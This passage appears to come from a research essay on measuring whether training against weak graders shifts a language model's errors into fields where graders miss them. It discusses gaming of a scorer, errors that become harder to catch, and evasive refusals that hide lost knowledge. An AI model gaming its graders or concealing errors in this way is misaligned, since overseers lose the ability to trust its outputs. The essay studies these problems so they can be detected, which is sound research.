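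### Errors that nobody found

The correction assumes that expert labels are right, but experts overlook mistakes too. Biologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many errors reviewers have missed:

estimated errors = (errors reviewer A found × errors reviewer B found) ÷ errors both found

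If one doctor finds 30 errors in a set of medical answers, another finds 24, and 18 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18, or 40. Together they found 36, so they both missed about four.

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the answers also contain 20 errors based on a false belief that both doctors hold. Neither doctor finds any of them, so the three counts stay the same, and the estimate is still 40 when the true number is 60.

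Software engineers have tested this method on documents with known defects. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from NASA software professionals who inspected documents with 15 to 29 defects each. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers. With three reviewers, even the version they recommend, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, typically underestimated the number of defects by 27%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam propose using experience from earlier inspections to correct the undercount. That would be difficult in a weak field, where nobody knows how many errors earlier reviewers missed.

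Model reviewers are likely to undercount more because they share many mistakes. Hossain and colleagues asked three leading models from different companies which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By their measure, six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small, weaker open models raised this to 3.8.

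Capture–recapture will probably undercount errors most in the weak field after training, because reviewers share more blind spots there and selection has already removed the errors that were easy to find. It therefore tends to understate both how concentrated errors are in that field and how much training moves them there. If it shows a rise in errors in medicine, the true rise is probably larger, and errors may have risen even if it shows no rise.

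### Refusals and vague answers

A model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 medical questions right and 30 wrong before training. After training, it gets 40 right and 5 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 55.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong answers per 100 attempts | 30 | 11 |
| Questions without a right answer, per 100 | 30 | 60 |

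After training, the model gives far fewer false answers to medical questions, but users fail to get a right answer twice as often as before, which would count as migration. Both measures are valid, so researchers should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and decide before training which of them counts as a failure.

Researchers can also repeat the questions with refusals blocked, as Yue and Vance did, to see whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. To catch evasion in longer answers, experts would need to list in advance the facts that a good answer must contain and count how many are missing.

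### Where one field ends

An error rate measured across a broad field can hide a shift of errors toward one part of it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 medical questions concern common conditions and 100 concern rare diseases, and the model starts with a 30% error rate on both. Training reduces the rate to 15% on common conditions but raises it to 50% on rare diseases. The error rate across all 1,000 questions still falls, from 30% to 18.5%.

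If researchers divide medicine into fifty specialties with 20 questions each, the model's error rate will rise in some of them by chance. Anyone who draws the boundaries after seeing the results can single out those specialties and find an effect that training didn't cause. Researchers should therefore fix the boundaries before training. They should also keep the same mix of questions throughout, because asking more medical questions after training would raise medicine's share of errors even if the model's error rate in medicine stayed the same.

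The hypothesis is about graders, so it may be better to group questions by how well graders judge them than by subject. Accuracy can also vary widely within a subject, as it did for Tseng and colleagues' models, which had both their highest and lowest accuracy on legal texts. But researchers have to form the groups using different questions from the ones they use to measure the model's errors. If they define the weak group as questions where a grader accepted a wrong answer, the model's error rate in that group starts at 100%. Some of those errors happened by chance, so the rate would fall on a retest even without training.

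### Materials that already exist

Researchers can measure graders' false-positive rates on existing collections of flawed answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long answers whose errors experts checked and described. It also reports how often models that are now dated, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, identified the specific error.

| | Correct | Flawed | Errors the best model identified |
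|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 62 | 160 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 191 | 191 | 69% |
| Solutions applying mathematical theorems | 95 | 95 | 87% |
| Sentences about US law | 200 | 196 | 82% |
| Sentences about surgery | 1,245 | 568 | 82% |

With 160 flawed medical solutions, researchers could estimate a false-positive rate to within about 8 points. The legal sentences come from 40 answers, so they provide less information than the same number of independent sentences would. A single clinician identified 34% of the medical errors, so gold labels in such fields require several experts. Researchers can't use the collection to measure how a model's own error rate changes, because the answers are fixed.

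Planting errors in correct work is easier, since whoever plants an error knows where it is. In *FLAWS* (2025), researchers inserted errors into scientific papers, and the best model at the time, GPT-5, identified 39% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a model searched for flaws planted in programs that predict medical outcomes. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each program always agreed, so it succeeded on 23 of 24 programs. The flaw it missed was the smallest of its kind.

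Graders will probably do better on planted errors than on the errors that remain after training, because some planted errors are obvious, while the remaining errors are ones the graders accepted during training. Testing graders on planted errors is therefore useful for comparing them before training, but it can't replace checking the trained model's own answers.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that only specialists can judge easily. These suit this study well because the same task can be given to a strong grader or a weak one. For gold labels on harder work, they also suggest research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorised the result. Such problems are close to the hard-to-check work that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues, but there may be few in any one field, and newer models will have been trained on the solutions.

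Researchers can also score each answer twice, once with a scorer the model could learn to game and once with a robust one. For a program, the first could be the few tests a user would run and the second a large hidden set. For a medical answer, they could be a layperson's rating and a specialist panel's verdict. Researchers train the model on the first score only and track the gap between the two scores in each field.

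A widening gap is a useful warning, but the gap can also shrink while the remaining errors become much harder to catch. Suppose the first scorer accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, and 30% of answers are wrong. It then overstates accuracy by 15 points. If training reduces wrong answers to 10% but makes the scorer accept 90% of them, the gap shrinks to 9 points. Researchers should therefore also use the robust score to identify the wrong answers and report what share of them the first scorer accepts.

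### What would refute the hypothesis

A study that finds no effect may have missed a real one, especially if its sample is small. Before training, researchers should decide the largest effect that would be too small to matter, such as a difference-in-differences of 3 points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent change must come from the method. A training run with a deliberately misled grader would test whether the study can detect migration at all, which it must be able to do before it can rule migration out elsewhere.

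In an experiment that assigns grader quality at random, the hypothesis that weak grading concentrates errors would fail if fields improved about equally under weak and strong grading despite a large difference in J. This would be roughly the expected result if skill carries over as well as Amodei hopes. If medicine fell behind just as far in the twin run with gold labels, errors would still have concentrated there, but because of the subject rather than the graders.

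Refuting migration requires at least one field where J is negative, meaning that graders prefer wrong answers. Where J is positive, theory predicts that errors will usually fall, so a fall there is little evidence either way. If errors also fell reliably where J is negative, something else, such as skill learned in other fields, would have to be outweighing the effect of the grading.

Researchers could rule out concealment if the original graders, judging old and new mistakes without knowing which were which, caught the new ones just as often. But if training leaves only 20 wrong answers in the sample, the estimate of the graders' false-positive rate could be off by about 20 points either way, so researchers would have to collect many more answers.
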